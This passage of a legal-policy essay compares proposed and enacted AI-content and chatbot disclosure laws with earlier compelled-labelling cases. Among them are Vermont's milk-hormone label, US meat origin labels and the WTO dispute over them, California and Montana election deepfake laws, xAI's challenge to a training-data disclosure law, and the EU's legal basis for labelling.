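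Dairy manufacturers sued, and the district judge refused to block the law. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Vermont, reversed that decision in 1996 by two votes to one. Vermont had not claimed health or safety as its reason for the law. The majority decided that this left only "consumer curiosity", which could not justify compelling even a true statement. Otherwise, it reasoned, states could make farmers disclose their cattle's feed, medicines and age at slaughter.

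The dissenting judge in *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy* called this an odd reading of the evidence. Vermonters had told the state that they worried about their own health, the cows' health and the survival of small dairy farms. Some also objected to manipulating nature, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Milk hormone labelling law enjoined appellate court*. The dissent seems right that these people were more than curious. But the majority's worry was also fair, because some consumers will want to know almost anything about how a product was made.

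In 2001 the same appeals court upheld Vermont's labels on light bulbs containing mercury, and limited its milk ruling to laws with no purpose beyond satisfying curiosity. The dairy manufacturers' lawyers had read the milk ruling more broadly. Rosenbaum and Taylor (1996), in *Federal Appeals Court Finds State Food Labeling Law Unconstitutional*, argued that it cast serious doubt on labels that merely satisfy a "right to know". In 2015 a federal judge in Vermont refused to block the state's label on genetically modified food, so the label could appear in shops the following year.

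Farmers who did not use the hormone could still say so in their advertising. In 2010 another appeals court struck down most of an Ohio rule that discouraged such claims. *Sixth Circuit invalidates milk labeling rule* (Tushnet, 2010) calls the case the "mirror image" of Vermont's. A state would probably have similar trouble stopping a publisher from truthfully advertising books written without AI.

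### Where the meat came from

A 2013 rule of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required labels on cuts of meat to say where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The label on a steak might say that the animal was born in Canada but raised and slaughtered in the United States. The American Meat Institute, a trade body for meat packers, argued that the government could compel such speech only to correct a deception, and that nobody was being deceived.

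The full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the rule in July 2014, with two judges dissenting. It held that the Zauderer test can apply when the government has a purpose other than preventing deception. The court found the government's interest substantial because of the long history of origin labels, evidence that shoppers wanted them and their possible use during an outbreak of food poisoning. It did not decide whether a weaker interest would have been enough. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result but wrote that informing consumers could not be a sufficient purpose, since every disclosure law does that. He relied on the government's traditional interest in supporting American farmers and manufacturers.

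The labels survived the packers' lawsuit, but they did not survive a trade dispute. Canada and Mexico had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2008 about an earlier version of the rule. Both countries sent many live cattle and pigs to the United States for slaughter. Packers that bought these animals had to track each one's origin, often by keeping them apart from American animals, so the cheapest way to comply was to buy only American animals.

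In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the US requirement to label meat with its country of origin discriminated against imported livestock. Packers had to gather detailed information, but much of it never reached shoppers, so informing shoppers could not justify the burden. The USDA responded in 2013 by requiring more detail on the labels, which also meant more sorting and record-keeping. The Appellate Body ruled against the new version in May 2015. That December, a WTO arbitrator set the retaliation that Canada and Mexico could impose at about $1 billion a year, and Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork within two weeks. Chicken, lamb and some other foods still need an origin label.

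Beef and pork producers may still choose to use a "Product of USA" label. Since 1 January 2026, they may do so only if the animal was born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. Before that, they could use it on meat from foreign animals that had only been processed there.

AI marks seem less vulnerable to this kind of trade complaint because domestic and foreign providers have the same duty, and neither has to sort its suppliers by nationality. But a government that required expensive local certification of watermarks could face a similar objection.

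### Which case an AI label resembles

An AI-generated picture of a kitchen may look just like a photograph, as milk from treated cows looks and tastes like other milk. If the picture only decorates a furniture advertisement, curiosity may be a viewer's only reason to care how it was made. Requiring a label on it would be a lot like requiring Vermont's blue dot. The meat label also described something shoppers could not see, but similar labels had existed for more than a century, and it had some value in tracing disease.

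A deepfake of a mayor taking a bribe may convince viewers that the bribe happened, and a customer may believe that a chatbot is a person. Vermont's milk buyers, by contrast, knew they were buying milk. A label that corrects a false belief is closer to the disclosure about court costs in Zauderer than to either food label, and it should be easier to defend. Maine's chatbot law and California's companion chatbot law already apply only where a reasonable person could be misled.

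Hidden watermarks are harder to classify, since people cannot read them without software. A provider could object that the state is making it speak, and the state could answer that a watermark is a technical standard, like a serial number. No American court seems to have ruled on this, or on whether California's 2019 bot law is constitutional.

A ruling on climate disclosure is the latest indication of how the Ninth Circuit might approach such cases. On 9 November 2026, the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the state probably could not make them report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains or publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

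By analogy, an AI provider would have a weak objection to a requirement to say that its own product is AI. A social media platform would have a stronger objection if a state required it, as China does, to judge whether other people's posts were synthetic. California's 2027 rule is narrower, since it only requires platforms to detect and show standard provenance data already in the file.

### Election deepfakes and satire

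States have had the most trouble with labels on political speech. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, allowed almost anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake to sue over it. It exempted satire only if the satire carried a notice saying it had been manipulated. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, later joined him.

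California argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract, and cited the fake Biden calls. It compared the notice required on satire to campaign finance disclosures, which courts review less strictly. The plaintiffs answered that the notice drowned out their message and that fact-checking was a less restrictive remedy.

Judge John Mendez agreed that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but struck the law down on 29 August 2025. His ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), gives several reasons:

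- The law punished deepfakes that might harm a candidate but not those that might help one.
- California could have used existing laws such as defamation, or banned only false statements about matters like the date and place of voting.
- The notice was so large that it would often have filled the whole screen, and a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".
- A smaller notice would still have been unfair, because it would have singled out satire while more harmful deepfakes needed no label.

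The judge may have been too confident in fact-checking. The plaintiffs' expert showed that platforms were adopting tools such as Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts, but their adoption does not prove that corrections appear before people vote. Still, under strict scrutiny, California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and it had not. The injunction protects only the three plaintiffs.

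A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block some election deepfakes and label others. In August 2025, the same judge ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He therefore did not need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). California appealed, and in March 2026 X Corp. (2026), which runs the social network X, filed a brief defending the judgment. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026), two groups that campaign for free speech online, also supported the judgment.

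A Montana law requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements that contain AI-generated material. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found it likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The state cannot enforce it against the former lawmaker and political action committee that sued (O'Neil, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026). Like AB 2839, the law treats attacks differently from praise. A law that covered both would avoid this problem but would probably still face strict scrutiny.

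### Commercial chatbots and anonymous authors

The main test of a commercial AI disclosure so far is xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argued that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets of little use to consumers and was an indirect attempt to influence what its models said.

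On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they could help people choose between AI models, and that nothing in the statute was aimed at controlling a model's output. But he applied the Central Hudson test instead of the more lenient Zauderer test, since the Supreme Court had rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his warning that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally insufficient, the same phrase used to strike down Vermont's milk label.

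The law remains in force while xAI appeals. In July 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) urged the Ninth Circuit to apply the Zauderer test, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argued that companies should not control access to information about their own systems.

A state should find it easier to defend a law requiring customer-service chatbots to identify themselves than one requiring companies to disclose training data. The chatbot disclosure is short and factual, reveals no trade secret and concerns a conversation about a purchase. A 1988 Supreme Court ruling on professional fundraisers also supports the state's case. The court held that a state could not make fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached the charity, but added that it could make them disclose that they were professionals. A chatbot's disclosure that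 it is automated similarly tells people who or what is speaking to them.

The legal outcome is less certain for companion chatbots. The user is often a paying customer, but the company could argue that the character is fiction and that the reminder New York requires every three hours interrupts the story. A state could reply that a chatbot, unlike a novel, answers the user's messages, and that some users come to believe the character is real.

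Requiring labels on bots that argue about politics also raises the problem of anonymity. In 1995 the Supreme Court overturned a $100 fine on Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman, for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A bot notice does not name the operator, but someone wrongly accused of running a bot may struggle to prove they are human without revealing their identity. California's 2019 law has a better chance than most of surviving a court challenge because it requires an intent to deceive, though courts would probably apply strict scrutiny where it covers bots used to influence votes.

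### Federal attempts to override state rules

Federal law can override a state's labeling requirement even if the requirement is constitutional under the First Amendment. Congress overrode state labeling requirements for email in 2003 and for genetically modified food in 2016. Supporters of a single national standard for AI argue that companies can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents answer that overriding state rules before Congress has written its own would leave people with no protection.

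In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump returned to the idea in an executive order that December. He told the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. He also called for legislation that would override many state AI laws but not those on child safety.

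An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge, and the FCC can act only within the powers Congress has given it. The order evidently did not deter California, which enacted its customer-service chatbot law and rewrote its watermark law in September 2026.

### The legal basis in the European Union

The EU's AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise national laws so that products and services can move freely between member countries. Companies there also have a right to free expression, but judges ask whether a restriction is proportionate, without a strong presumption against compelled speech. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a requirement that health warnings cover 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring a warning to cover 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks.

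In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that France could require labels showing where milk came from only if there was a proven link between the milk's origin and its quality. Shoppers' belief in such a link was not enough. The result resembles the ruling against Vermont, but it came from EU food law, which limits the labels that national governments can add to those the EU requires. That law does not stop the EU itself from requiring a label across the whole market, as the EU did with Article 50.
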